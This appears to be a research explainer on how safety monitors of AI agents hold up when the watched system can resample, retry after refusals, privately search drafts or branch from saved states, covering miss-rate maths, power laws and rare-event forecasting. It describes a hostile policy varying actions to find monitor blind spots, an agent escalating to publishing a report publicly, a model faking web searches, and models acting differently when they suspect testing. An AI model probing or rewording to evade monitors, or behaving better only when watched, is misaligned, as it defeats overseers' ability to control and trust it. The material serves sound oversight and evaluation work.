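# How well a monitor holds up when the AI system it watches can retry

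## What does it mean for an AI system to retry against a monitor?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so its output can edit files, run commands or send messages. Some of those actions do damage, so people who deploy agents often use a second model, a set of tests or a written rule to check each proposed action before it runs. Researchers call the agent the policy and the check the monitor. A typical monitor gives each action a suspicion score and refuses any action that scores at or above a threshold its operator has chosen. Software tests fit the same description, with the number of failed tests as the score and a threshold of one.

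A lower threshold catches more bad actions and also refuses more good ones. To see how a given threshold performs, an evaluator can submit a batch of actions, once each, and count. Suppose a policy proposes 1,000 actions, 100 of them bad, with these invented results:

| | Monitor passes | Monitor refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 5 (misses) | 95 | 100 |
| Acceptable actions | 882 | 18 (false alarms) | 900 |
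| Total | 887 | 113 | 1,000 |

A miss is a bad action that the monitor passes. With five misses among 100 bad actions, the miss rate per try is 5 percent, written q = 0.05. A false alarm is an acceptable action that the monitor refuses, and here the rate is 18 in 900, or 2 percent. Precision is the share of passed actions that are acceptable, here 882 of 887, or 99.4 percent. Precision depends on the policy as well as the monitor. If half of the 1,000 actions were bad, the same monitor with the same error rates would pass 25 bad actions and 490 acceptable ones, and its precision would drop to about 95 percent.

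Filling in such a table requires audits as well as the monitor's verdicts. An audit is a slower, more reliable examination of an attempt, usually by a person. Audits are expensive, so it matters which actions the overseer chooses to audit. In the example, auditing all 113 refused actions would find 95 bad ones, while auditing the 887 passed actions would find five. Sometimes a more thorough automated check can replace the person. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran a much larger set of hidden tests on computer programs that had passed the standard tests of two coding benchmarks. The misses were the programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones.

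The term "false positive" can refer to opposite errors. Stroebl and colleagues use it for a wrong program that passes the tests, as do most papers on verifiers, the general name for automatic checks of a model's output. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, likewise defines the false positive rate as the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong answer. But *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, uses "false positive" for a harmless action that the monitor blocks and "false negative" for a dangerous action that gets through. Both usages are correct, because a verifier looks for right answers and a safety monitor looks for danger. The terms "miss" and "false alarm" avoid the confusion.

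Every number in the table is for a single try. An agent at work usually gets more than one, and then the 5 percent figure no longer measures the overseer's actual risk.

### Resampling, retrying and private search

In resampling, an overseer who dislikes one output gives the policy the same instructions again, without telling it about the earlier outputs or that any were rejected. Programmers routinely do this with models they have no reason to distrust, generating solutions until one passes the tests. The overseer decides how many outputs to draw, and the monitor's verdicts determine which one is used. The overseer can keep a complete record because it receives every output, though software built only to find a working answer may discard the rejected ones.

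When an AI system retries against a monitor, it learns that the monitor refused an action and uses that information to propose another. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares this sequential procedure with resampling as ways of testing language models. Under resampling, every attempt y at a task x comes from the same distribution, π(y | x). Under the sequential procedure, each attempt comes from π(y | x, h), where h is the history of all earlier attempts and the replies to them. The distribution shifts after every refusal, so a miss rate measured on first attempts need not hold for the second or the tenth. Retrying also leaves an ordered list of refused attempts, if the overseer keeps it.

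Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can retry against a monitor in its "auto mode". A classifier screens many of the agent's actions before they run, and when it refuses one, the agent receives a reason and may propose something else. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks a human for approval again. In an unattended run, the refused action does not run, but the agent keeps working. Anthropic's configuration guide explains that the user can also pick an action from a list of refused ones and mark it for another try.

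Safety researchers sharpened the question of repeated tries with tests that assume a hostile policy, one that looks for a way to get a bad action through. But honest agents retry too. An honest agent should try again after a false alarm, and Anthropic relies on this so that the session can continue after one retry. Persistence can also lead an honest agent to a worse action than its first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which the classifier blocked. The agent didn't have to be working against its user to do this, since it was trying the next way it could think of to finish its task.

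The third kind of repetition, private search, happens before the monitor sees anything. The policy drafts several candidates and submits only one. This is an ordinary planning technique. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes an agent that proposes candidate actions, predicts the consequences of each with an internal model of its surroundings, and selects the sequence it expects to make the most progress. *WebATLAS* (2025) describes a similar agent that uses websites. A language model acting as a critic criticises each candidate as if it were the final choice, and the best simulated course determines the real action. The agent thereby avoids steps it cannot take back, "since no action is executed" during the comparison.

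In private search, the policy chooses which draft to submit using only its own predictions, without feedback from the monitor. The monitor's log shows a single submission and no refusals. If the operator stores the agent's written reasoning, it may contain traces of the discarded drafts, but no monitor verdicts on them. Resampling and retrying add tries, each with its own chance of a miss, whereas private search leaves one try and changes which action the monitor sees. The average miss rate over all the drafts may therefore be a poor guide to the miss rate for the selected draft.

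An agent can also combine these kinds of retrying. After a refusal, it may go through dozens of drafts before it submits again, so the number of submissions in a log is only a lower bound on the number of candidates the agent considered.

### Branching from a saved state

Branching means following several continuations from one saved state. In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built a version for agents that work on files. The system freezes the starting state and gives each branch its own copy to change, hidden from the other branches. The first branch to succeed, for instance by passing the tests, writes its changes back to the original, and the system then invalidates the others. Abandoning a branch leaves the original files unchanged.

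Branching is more a mechanism that can serve any kind of repetition than a separate kind. Wang and Zheng's software library offers best-of-n, which runs n candidates and passes on the highest-scoring one, as well as sequential retries that feed each failure into the next attempt and searches through whole trees of strategies. The implications for an overseer depend on what the monitor checks. If it checks every action in every branch, each branch adds more tries, and each refusal can be logged. If it checks only the result that the winning branch returns, the rest of the exploration is private search, however many branches there were.

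Systems also differ in who can start a branch. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the user, the software around the agent or the agent itself can save a state, return to it, or split off a new branch. Returning restores the files and running programs, and it reverses supported changes to outside services such as databases. It does not rewind the agent's context, the text that serves as its memory of the session, so the agent goes back to the same starting point with a record of what failed last time. This is very useful for legitimate work. In a Mario platform game, an agent that could retry from saved states scored fifteen times as high as one that could not.

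An AI system that returns its environment to a saved state but remembers its earlier attempt is retrying, even if no visible trace of that attempt remains. Guo and colleagues store a description of each saved state and what happened after it separately from the state itself, so the description survives a return. An overseer who wants to count refusals across branches needs to store the monitor's log separately too.

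### Replies, stopping rules and the source of errors

The harm from retrying depends first on what the policy learns from a refusal. Under resampling, it learns nothing. For sequential attempts, Yen and colleagues distinguish three levels of reply: a bare verdict of pass or fail; the checker's raw output, such as the tests that failed and sometimes the results they expected; and a written critique from another model, which may or may not have access to the grading criteria. Claude Code's refusals usually name the rule that the classifier matched, so they give more information than a bare verdict but much less than a critique. Even a bare verdict rules out one candidate, and more detailed replies can help the next attempt much more.

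The overseer also learns from refusals. In the table above, 95 of the 113 refusals were for bad actions, so a refusal is strong evidence of a bad attempt. If the policy almost never proposed anything bad, most refusals would be false alarms, and a refusal would be much weaker evidence.

Retry procedures also differ in when they stop. Both procedures in *Seq@K* end at the first attempt that passes or after K attempts, while the systems that Stroebl and colleagues studied could in principle retry forever. Because a refusal leads to another attempt and the process ends at the first pass, correct refusals don't change the outcome if a bad action later passes. Under such a rule, the chance of at least one miss can only grow as the budget does. Other rules behave differently. Iyengar analyses a selector that draws a fixed number of candidates, picks at random among those the verifier accepted,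 and submits nothing if it accepted none. A limit on refusals ends the process after a set number of them, before anything bad has passed, and hands the decision to a person if one is available.

The remaining fact, and the hardest to see in a table, is whether the monitor errs by chance or has blind spots, which are kinds of bad action that it consistently passes. Measurement science has a standard version of this distinction. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's vocabulary, defines random error as the component of error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and systematic error as the component that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner".

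Suppose two monitors each miss 5 percent of bad actions. The first has an independent 5 percent chance of passing a bad action each time one is submitted, while the second always passes a particular twentieth of bad actions and always refuses the rest. If each action is tried only once, both monitors are expected to miss the same number. Now suppose the policy resubmits the same bad action after a refusal, which is plausible because Yen and colleagues found that some models resubmit a failed attempt unchanged. The chance of a miss within two submissions rises to 9.75 percent (1 − 0.95²) with the first monitor but stays at 5 percent with the second, which refuses the same action again. If the policy varies its attempts, however, it may find an action that the second monitor passes, and every later action of that kind will also pass.

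Whether repeated readings help the overseer also depends on whether the monitor's errors vary from one reading to the next. Suppose the monitor reads each action three times and follows the majority. This lowers a 5 percent miss rate to about 0.7 percent if the errors are independent between readings, but leaves it at 5 percent if they all come from blind spots, which the monitor misses every time. Iyengar models the cases in between by giving each answer its own probability of acceptance on a repeated reading. If those probabilities are all 0 or 1, extra readings change nothing.

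Real judges' mistakes seem to come partly from blind spots rather than chance. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. If the judges had erred independently, that many would rarely have accepted the same wrong answer unless each of them accepted wrong answers most of the time. The proportion may not carry over to monitors of agents, because these were mistakes in mathematics and nobody was trying to get them past the judges.

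## How fast does the chance of a miss grow with the number of tries?

The simplest case is a monitor that errs only by chance, with the same miss rate q on every try. It refuses one bad action with probability 1 − q, two in a row with probability (1 − q)², and k in a row with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of at least one miss in k tries is what remains:

P(at least one miss) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With the 5 percent miss rate from the earlier table, the chance of at least one miss is 40 percent after ten tries, first exceeds one half at the fourteenth, and reaches 99.4 percent after 100. A policy that keeps submitting until something gets past the monitor needs 1/q tries on average, which is 20 here.

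When kq is small, the formula is close to kq, because (1 − q)^k multiplies out to 1 − kq plus a negligible correction of roughly (kq)²/2. For ten tries at q = 0.1 percent, the exact formula gives 0.996 percent and kq gives 1 percent. For ten tries at q = 5 percent, the formula gives 40 percent and kq gives 50 percent, so kq is a poor estimate. But if the miss rate on every try is q, the total chance of a miss still cannot exceed kq, even when the tries are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances.

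The product kq is also the expected number of misses if the policy makes all k tries, which is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day. They use the same product to approximate the chance of at least one, which would make a harmful output certain every day. The exact formula gives about 63 percent, because some days have two or more harmful outputs and others have none. The same figure holds whenever kq = 1 and k is large.

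An overseer can use the shortcut to set a target miss rate. To keep the chance of a miss below 1 percent over 100 tries, the miss rate per try must be about 0.01 percent, which is 1/500 of the rate for the monitor in the table.

### When some tasks are harder than others

The formula assumes that every bad action is equally likely to pass. A real monitor may catch nearly every attempt to delete a database but often pass a subtle change to a configuration file. Here, a task is one bad outcome that the policy is trying to bring about, and a try is one action it submits toward that outcome. Each task has its own miss rate.

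Suppose the monitor's miss rate is 4 percent on half the tasks and zero on the other half, so the average on the first try is 2 percent. The policy can succeed on at most half the tasks, however many times it tries, but the formula 1 − (1 − q)^k with q = 2 percent approaches 100 percent. Whenever miss rates vary between tasks, the formula overstates the average chance of a miss over two or more tries. This is because (1 − q)^k, the chance that the monitor refuses every time, falls steeply and then flattens out as q rises, so its average across tasks is higher than its value at the average miss rate. For a given average, the policy is therefore most likely to succeed when every task has the same miss rate, as long as it stays with the task it has.

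Statisticians often describe such spreads with the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). Beta(0.1, 4.9) has an average of 2 percent and is very uneven. About three-fifths of the tasks have a miss rate below 0.1 percent. Only about 6 percent of the tasks have one above 10 percent, yet these supply nearly two-thirds of the average. The average chance that the monitor refuses k tries in a row is a product of k factors, (4.9/5) × (5.9/6) × (6.9/7) and so on, which gives these results:

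| Tries | Chance of a miss, every task at 2% | Chance of a miss, Beta(0.1, 4.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 11% |
| 100 | 87% | 27% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 42% |

Each factor in the product is the chance that the monitor refuses the next try on a task where it has refused all the earlier ones. The miss rate on these remaining tasks is 2 percent on the first try, 0.67 percent on the eleventh and about 0.1 percent on the hundred-and-first. It falls because the easy tasks have already produced a miss and dropped out, leaving the hard ones, so an overseer should not conclude that the monitor is improving.

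The lower figures in the last column apply only if the policy keeps retrying the same task. If it moves to a new, random task after each refusal, every try has the average miss rate of 2 percent, and the chance of a miss in 100 tries is again 87 percent. The same holds for 100 agents that each try a different task once. A policy that could recognise tasks with high miss rates in advance would have an even higher chance of a miss, since 6 percent of tasks have miss rates above 10 percent.

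### Exponential for one task, a power law on average

For a single task, the chance that the monitor refuses all k tries is (1 − q)^k. This falls exponentially, with each further try removing the same fraction of what is left. The average over uneven tasks falls much more slowly. In the Beta example, it is 89 percent at ten tries, 73 percent at 100 and 58 percent at 1,000, so each tenfold increase in tries removes about a fifth of what is left. This is a power law, with the average proportional to k raised to a fixed power, here about −0.1.

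Tasks with lower miss rates take more tries, on average, to produce a miss. After k tries, a task with a miss rate far above 1/k has almost certainly produced one, and a task with a miss rate far below 1/k almost certainly hasn't. The share of tasks without a miss is therefore roughly the share with miss rates below 1/k. If the share of tasks with miss rates below x shrinks in proportion to x^b as x approaches zero, the share without a miss after k tries shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) as k grows.

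Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked this out for language models in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. Earlier researchers had reported power laws when models made many attempts at a set of tasks, which was puzzling because independent attempts should give exponentials. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed one collection of attempts by Pythia models to solve 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, and another of repeated tests of whether commercial and open models would comply with 159 harmful requests. A success in either collection corresponds mathematically to a miss by a monitor. For each individual problem or request, the chance of failing every attempt fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but averaged across the set, it followed a power law for most models.

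They also proved when to expect a power law. Let p be the success rate on a single attempt and k the number of attempts. If the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), the average failure rate falls as k^(−b) for large k. Under mild conditions, a power law also implies a density of that shape near zero. A uniform spread of success rates starting at zero gives 1/k, and a Beta(α, β) distribution gives k^(−α), which is where the −0.1 above comes from. Only the lower tail matters for large k, because tasks with success rates of 25 and 75 percent are both almost certain to succeed at least once in a few dozen attempts.

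No power law appears when the success rates have a floor above zero. In the second collection, Llama 3 8B complied with every harmful request at least once within the number of attempts allowed, and the average success rate rose faster than any power law. With a monitor like this, there would be no hard tasks to slow the policy down. An operator has to measure which case applies to their monitor, because Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the power laws arise partly because people deliberately build benchmarks with tasks ranging from easy to hard, and nobody selects a deployed agent's bad actions that way.

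Figures from Iyengar show how much uneven difficulty can matter over ten tries. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 128 MATH problems 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be correct on 96 percent of them (1 − 0.73^10). The actual figure, calculated from the measured solve rate on each problem, was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. With up to 10,000 samples per problem, however, the share with at least one correct answer, which researchers call coverage, reached 98 percent, so the model eventually solved most of those 44.

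Difficulty is just as uneven in agents' work. Iyengar also examined 175 AI systems that attempted the same 500 real software issues. No system resolved 26 of the issues, and 67 were each resolved by fewer than 5 percent of the systems. Going by the MATH result, an overseer who calculated from the average miss rate would exaggerate the risk over ten tries, and a test that stopped at ten tries would make the hard tasks look safer than they are against a policy that gets thousands of tries.

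### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose an evaluator submits 300 bad actions and the monitor refuses them all. The best single estimate of q is then zero, but a monitor with a sizeable miss rate could also refuse all 300 by luck. If q were 1 percent, this would happen with probability 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The test therefore rules out miss rates above 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, but it doesn't rule out lower ones. More generally, the rule of three states that after n tests with no events, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

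If a monitor misses 1 percent of attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of missing at least one in 100 independent tries. A monitor could therefore score perfectly on 300 single tries and still be more likely than not to miss at least one attempt by a policy that gets 100 tries at the same odds.

The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of tries. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a miss over k independent tries is at most 5 percent, the evaluator needs n tests without a miss, where n/k = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58.4. Allowing 100 tries therefore requires about 5,840 tests. Lowering the acceptable chance of a miss to 1 percent raises the requirement to about 298 tests per try. Limiting the number of tries reduces the testing needed to support a safety claim, aside from any effect on the risk itself.

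Medical researchers use the rule of three for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing such trials, warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment does not cause a suspected side effect, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. The same question applies to monitors. In a test with planted bad actions, the evaluator knows which actions the monitor should have refused. In ordinary use, only audits reveal misses, so a week with no reported misses may still contain several.

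The rule also applies to subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, makes this point about age groups and sexes. If 60 of the 300 bad actions were attempts to leak data, the upper limit for that kind of action is 3/60, or 5 percent, and the other 240 tests don't lower it. If a blind spot covers one bad action in 200, a random sample of 300 bad actions has a 22 percent chance of including none from the blind spot.

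### Why one number is not enough

Two systems with similar results on one try can have very different results after many. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. They first collected one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each. On the single answer, Phi-4 gave harmful output for 1.0 percent of the requests and Llama-3.1-8B for 1.6 percent. Across the 10,000 sampled answers, Phi-4 gave harmful output at least once for 27 percent of the requests and Llama-3.1-8B for 74 percent. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 percent but ended ten points lower than Llama-3.1-8B. The study tested the models' own refusals, not a separate monitor, but monitors' results can diverge in the same way, and an evaluator who reported only single-try results would miss the difference.

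Scoring errors can also distort such a curve most at high numbers of tries. Angell and colleagues used another language model to judge which outputs were harmful. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, independently each time, then 63 percent of requests will have at least one false positive after 10,000 harmless answers each. The published figures may include some false positives, and an evaluator who finds rare misses after thousands of tries should have a person check them.

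A useful report therefore gives the chance of at least one miss at several values of k, up to the largest number of tries the policy could have in deployment. An evaluator can estimate all of these from one set of n independent tries at a task, as long as n is at least the largest k. If s of the n tries are misses, the chance that a random selection of k tries contains no miss is C(n − s, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Subtracting this from 1 gives an unbiased estimate for every k up to n. With two misses in 100 tries, for example, the estimate at k = 10 is 19.1 percent. Putting the observed 2 percent straight into the basic formula gives 18.3 percent. That method gives estimates that are slightly too low on average because the formula is concave in the miss rate. Averaging the unbiased estimates over tasks preserves the effect of uneven difficulty,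 as long as the evaluator made repeated tries at each task and did not pool the results into one rate.

The report also has to state what the policy was told. For any policy and any monitor, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_k)

where q₁ is the miss rate on the first try and each later q is the miss rate on that try when the monitor has refused all the ones before. Under resampling against a fixed monitor, the later rates stay constant on one task and fall on average across uneven tasks, as in the Beta example. Under retrying, they can rise. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, whose title refers to the share of problems solved within k attempts, explicitly exclude methods in which a model reflects on its earlier failures or repairs its code from feedback. Their statistics assume a fresh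 draw with a fixed probability each time.

A curve from resampling and one from retrying measure different things, even when the monitor, tasks and values of k are the same. To make a curve interpretable, the evaluator needs to record whether the policy knew about earlier refusals, what each reply contained, whether the policy kept its memory between tries and whether it could switch tasks.

Small changes in wording also matter. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful request, without trying to trick the target model, and found that rewording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose from about one in seven million to about one in 700. A policy that rewords its action after each refusal may face a different miss rate on each try, so a measurement that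 resubmits one fixed wording can badly understate how often the policy would get past the monitor.

### Forecasting from small tests

An evaluator may need to estimate the chance of a miss at 10,000 tries from only 50. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but Kazdan and colleagues showed why fitting a line to the results and extending it works badly with little data. The estimates for different numbers of tries all come from the same data, so they are not independent. They also differ in reliability, and a power law may hold only at numbers of tries beyond those tested. In their experiments, the extended lines sometimes predicted success rates above 100 percent. An earlier method from Schaeffer's group, which fits a curve to the spread of difficulty, avoided predictions above 100 percent but consistently underestimated success at large numbers of tries.

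Kazdan and colleagues fit a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem, then use it to calculate the average chance of at least one success in k attempts. They also make more attempts on hard problems, because the problems with the lowest success rates determine the result at large k. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, or, if there is a tie, to the tied problem with the fewest attempts. On mathematics, programming and harmful-request data with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, this method came closest to the true curves. But 10,000 attempts cannot reliably measure success rates below about one in 10,000, so the experiments don't show how well the method works for rarer events.

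The best model also depends on what is being forecast. Iyengar used 32 samples per task to forecast results up to 8,192 samples on mathematics and programming problems. With a simulated verifier that sometimes accepted wrong answers, a power law's forecast of the share of tasks with a correct final answer was off by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 for a model that included the verifier's errors. The power law's forecast kept rising, while the true share levelled off at the verifier's precision. With real tests on programming-contest problems, the errors were much closer, at 2.8 points for the power law and 2.1 for the other model. For forecasts of coverage alone, the power law was slightly more accurate, with an error of 2.6 points compared with 3.3.

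The chance of at least one miss in k tries is mathematically the same kind of quantity as coverage, so a power law is a reasonable tool for an overseer who only wants to know whether anything bad will get through. The verifier's errors matter much more when judging whether the action that finally passed was good.

A developer about to release a model has to make a different extrapolation, from a small number of queries to a very large one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A thousand test queries might produce no bad answers even though their elicitation probabilities range from practically zero to perhaps one in a thousand. If the model gives one answer to each of n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_n, the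 chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n), which is the basic law with a different probability on each try. Uneven difficulty doesn't protect the developer here, because every query is a fresh draw and a large deployment will eventually include some of the worst queries.

To predict how bad those worst queries are, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, suggests that among high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test, use it to find the score that only one query in n would exceed, and convert that score back to a probability. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after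 one of the standard distributions for extremes.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 percent have elicitation probabilities above one in a million, or 10^(−6), and the top 0.1 percent have probabilities above one in 10,000, or 10^(−4). Going ten times further into the tail has multiplied the exponent by two-thirds. The method assumes that each further tenfold step does the same, so the exponent becomes −2.67 for the worst query in 10,000 and −1.78 for the worst in 100,000. An exponent of −1.78 is a probability of 1.7 percent, far higher than any in the test.

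Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler baseline that assumed the scores were normally distributed. This is an improvement because underestimates are the dangerous error. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72 percent within a factor of ten describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer can use these forecasts to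 estimate roughly how large a risk is, but not to certify that it lies below a precise limit.

The results also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the people sending them don't adapt to the model's answers. The deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests. For most of the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword as a stand-in for all harmful answers, because sampling enough answers would have taken too much compute. An overseer could apply the same procedure to a monitor by measuring the miss rate on each of many bad tasks and extrapolating to the worst task in a larger set. The assumption about adapting is the most likely to fail, because a policy that retries after refusals adapts by definition.

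### Research on rare behaviour in 2026

Newer work has mostly tried to measure the small probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate for the original. On their tests it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Unlike the method of Jones and colleagues, which relies on fixed sentences, this one covers harmful answers in general, but it requires access to the model's internal workings. Angell and colleagues then used the estimates from 30 percent of their paraphrased requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70 percent, with good results.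 They split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request could fall on both sides, which makes the forecast easier than one for entirely new requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a different sampling technique whose estimates could be used in the same forecasting method.

The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. It estimates a very small probability as the product of several larger ones. If 10 percent of prompts lead to answers above some moderate level of severity, 10 percent of those exceed a higher level, and 10 percent of those reach the level of interest, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. At each stage the method generates new prompts near the ones that reached the last level, so it doesn't rely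 on the rare event turning up by chance. It needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The method requires a graded measure of the behaviour, and the estimate depends on which artificial distribution of prompts the evaluator chose. Eshra and colleagues say the figures are for comparing models, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

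Finding examples of a rare behaviour remains hard. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods that train a model to produce probable examples of a behaviour that the original model rarely shows. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples from the original model until it has enough examples and then trains on them. This baseline still requires the extensive sampling that the other methods were meant to avoid.

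In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach and made the test resemble deployment. Working at OpenAI, they took real conversations with an earlier model, generated the next reply with a new model, and counted the misbehaviour. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for cases where the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, though they were better for most of the kinds whose rates changed substantially.

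Even this approach will probably miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. By the basic law, the chance of seeing it at least once is 9.5 percent. Replaying real conversations does help with another weakness of forecasts from tests. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, which would make the forecast too low. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations.

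## How far can an action be trusted if it passed only after refusals?

An overseer looking at an action that has just passed needs to know the chance that this particular action is bad, not the chance of at least one miss in a whole series of tries. The overseer can calculate the first chance with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The evidence includes every refusal that came before the pass.

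Suppose a policy works on two kinds of task that the overseer cannot tell apart. On ordinary tasks, which make up 95 percent, it proposes a harmful action 1 percent of the time. On the other 5 percent, the risky tasks, it proposes one 90 percent of the time, perhaps because the most obvious way to finish the job does damage. The monitor has the same error rates as in the opening example, so it misses 5 percent of harmful actions and refuses 2 percent of harmless ones. After each refusal the policy draws a new action with the same odds, and it stops at the first pass. For 100,000 tasks, the expected results are:

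| Try | Ordinary tasks still open | Risky tasks still open | Harmless passes | Harmful passes | Harmful share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 | 5,000 | 92,659 | 273 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 2,784 | 4,285 | 3,120 | 194 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 82 | 3,672 | 439 | 165 | 27% |
| 4 | 2 | 3,147 | 311 | 142 | 31% |

The monitor is as accurate in the last row as in the first, but the mix of tasks has changed. It refuses 2.9 percent of proposals on ordinary tasks and 85.7 percent on risky ones, so each refusal multiplies the odds that the task is risky by about 29. The odds start at 1 to 19, rise to about 3 to 2 after one refusal and reach 45 to 1 after two. After that, nearly every open task is risky, and the harmful share levels off at 31.5 percent, its level for risky tasks alone.

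If the policy can retry until an action passes, 1.6 percent of all tasks end in a harmful action, compared with 0.27 percent if it gets one try. With retries, five-sixths of the harmful actions come from the 7 percent of tasks where the monitor refused the first attempt, so a refusal is a good reason to audit whatever passes next.

The effect depends on the policy proposing harm more often on some tasks than on others. If it proposed harm at the average rate of 5.45 percent on every task, the harmful share of passed actions would be 0.3 percent on every try. The effect also shrinks as the monitor's false alarm rate rises. At a rate of 20 percent, many refusals would fall on ordinary tasks, and the harmful share on the second try would be only 1.3 percent. A refusal therefore gives the overseer more reason to worry when the monitor rarely refuses harmless actions.

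### Evidence from code and mathematics

Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in programs written by models. The more attempts a model needed before a program passed the standard tests, the more likely that program was to fail the hidden tests. The cause was again uneven difficulty. Most problems were either easy or hard for a given model, and the programs that passed on hard problems were more often faulty ones that the standard tests had failed to catch.

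They also built a two-type model like the one above, using rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama solved 87 percent of attempts on easy problems, which made up 58 percent of the set, and 13 percent of attempts on hard ones. The tests passed every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, 16 percent of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42 percent on the second and 58 percent on the third.

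Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, tested the same idea with human experts. They were studying how to collect training data for mathematical reasoning, which is often done by sampling many solutions and keeping one that a verifier approves. They had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions per problem and checked each final answer against a reference. They then grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an approved and a rejected solution, and had approved solutions from each group judged again. Three mathematicians with PhDs judged 100 solutions per group without knowing which group each came from, and two language models judged 1,000 per group.

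| Judge | Wrong, 2 attempts needed | Wrong, 3–4 attempts | Wrong, 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28 and 35 percent could easily be chance, but the one between 28 and 49 percent is unlikely to be. Both model judges also found that the share of wrong solutions roughly doubled from the first group to the last. The increase is therefore more certain than the exact share in each group. The shares also reflect a strict standard. The model judges were told to count a solution as wrong if its reasoning was unsound, even if the final answer was right. The experts probably applied a similar standard, since the verifier had already matched every final answer to the reference.

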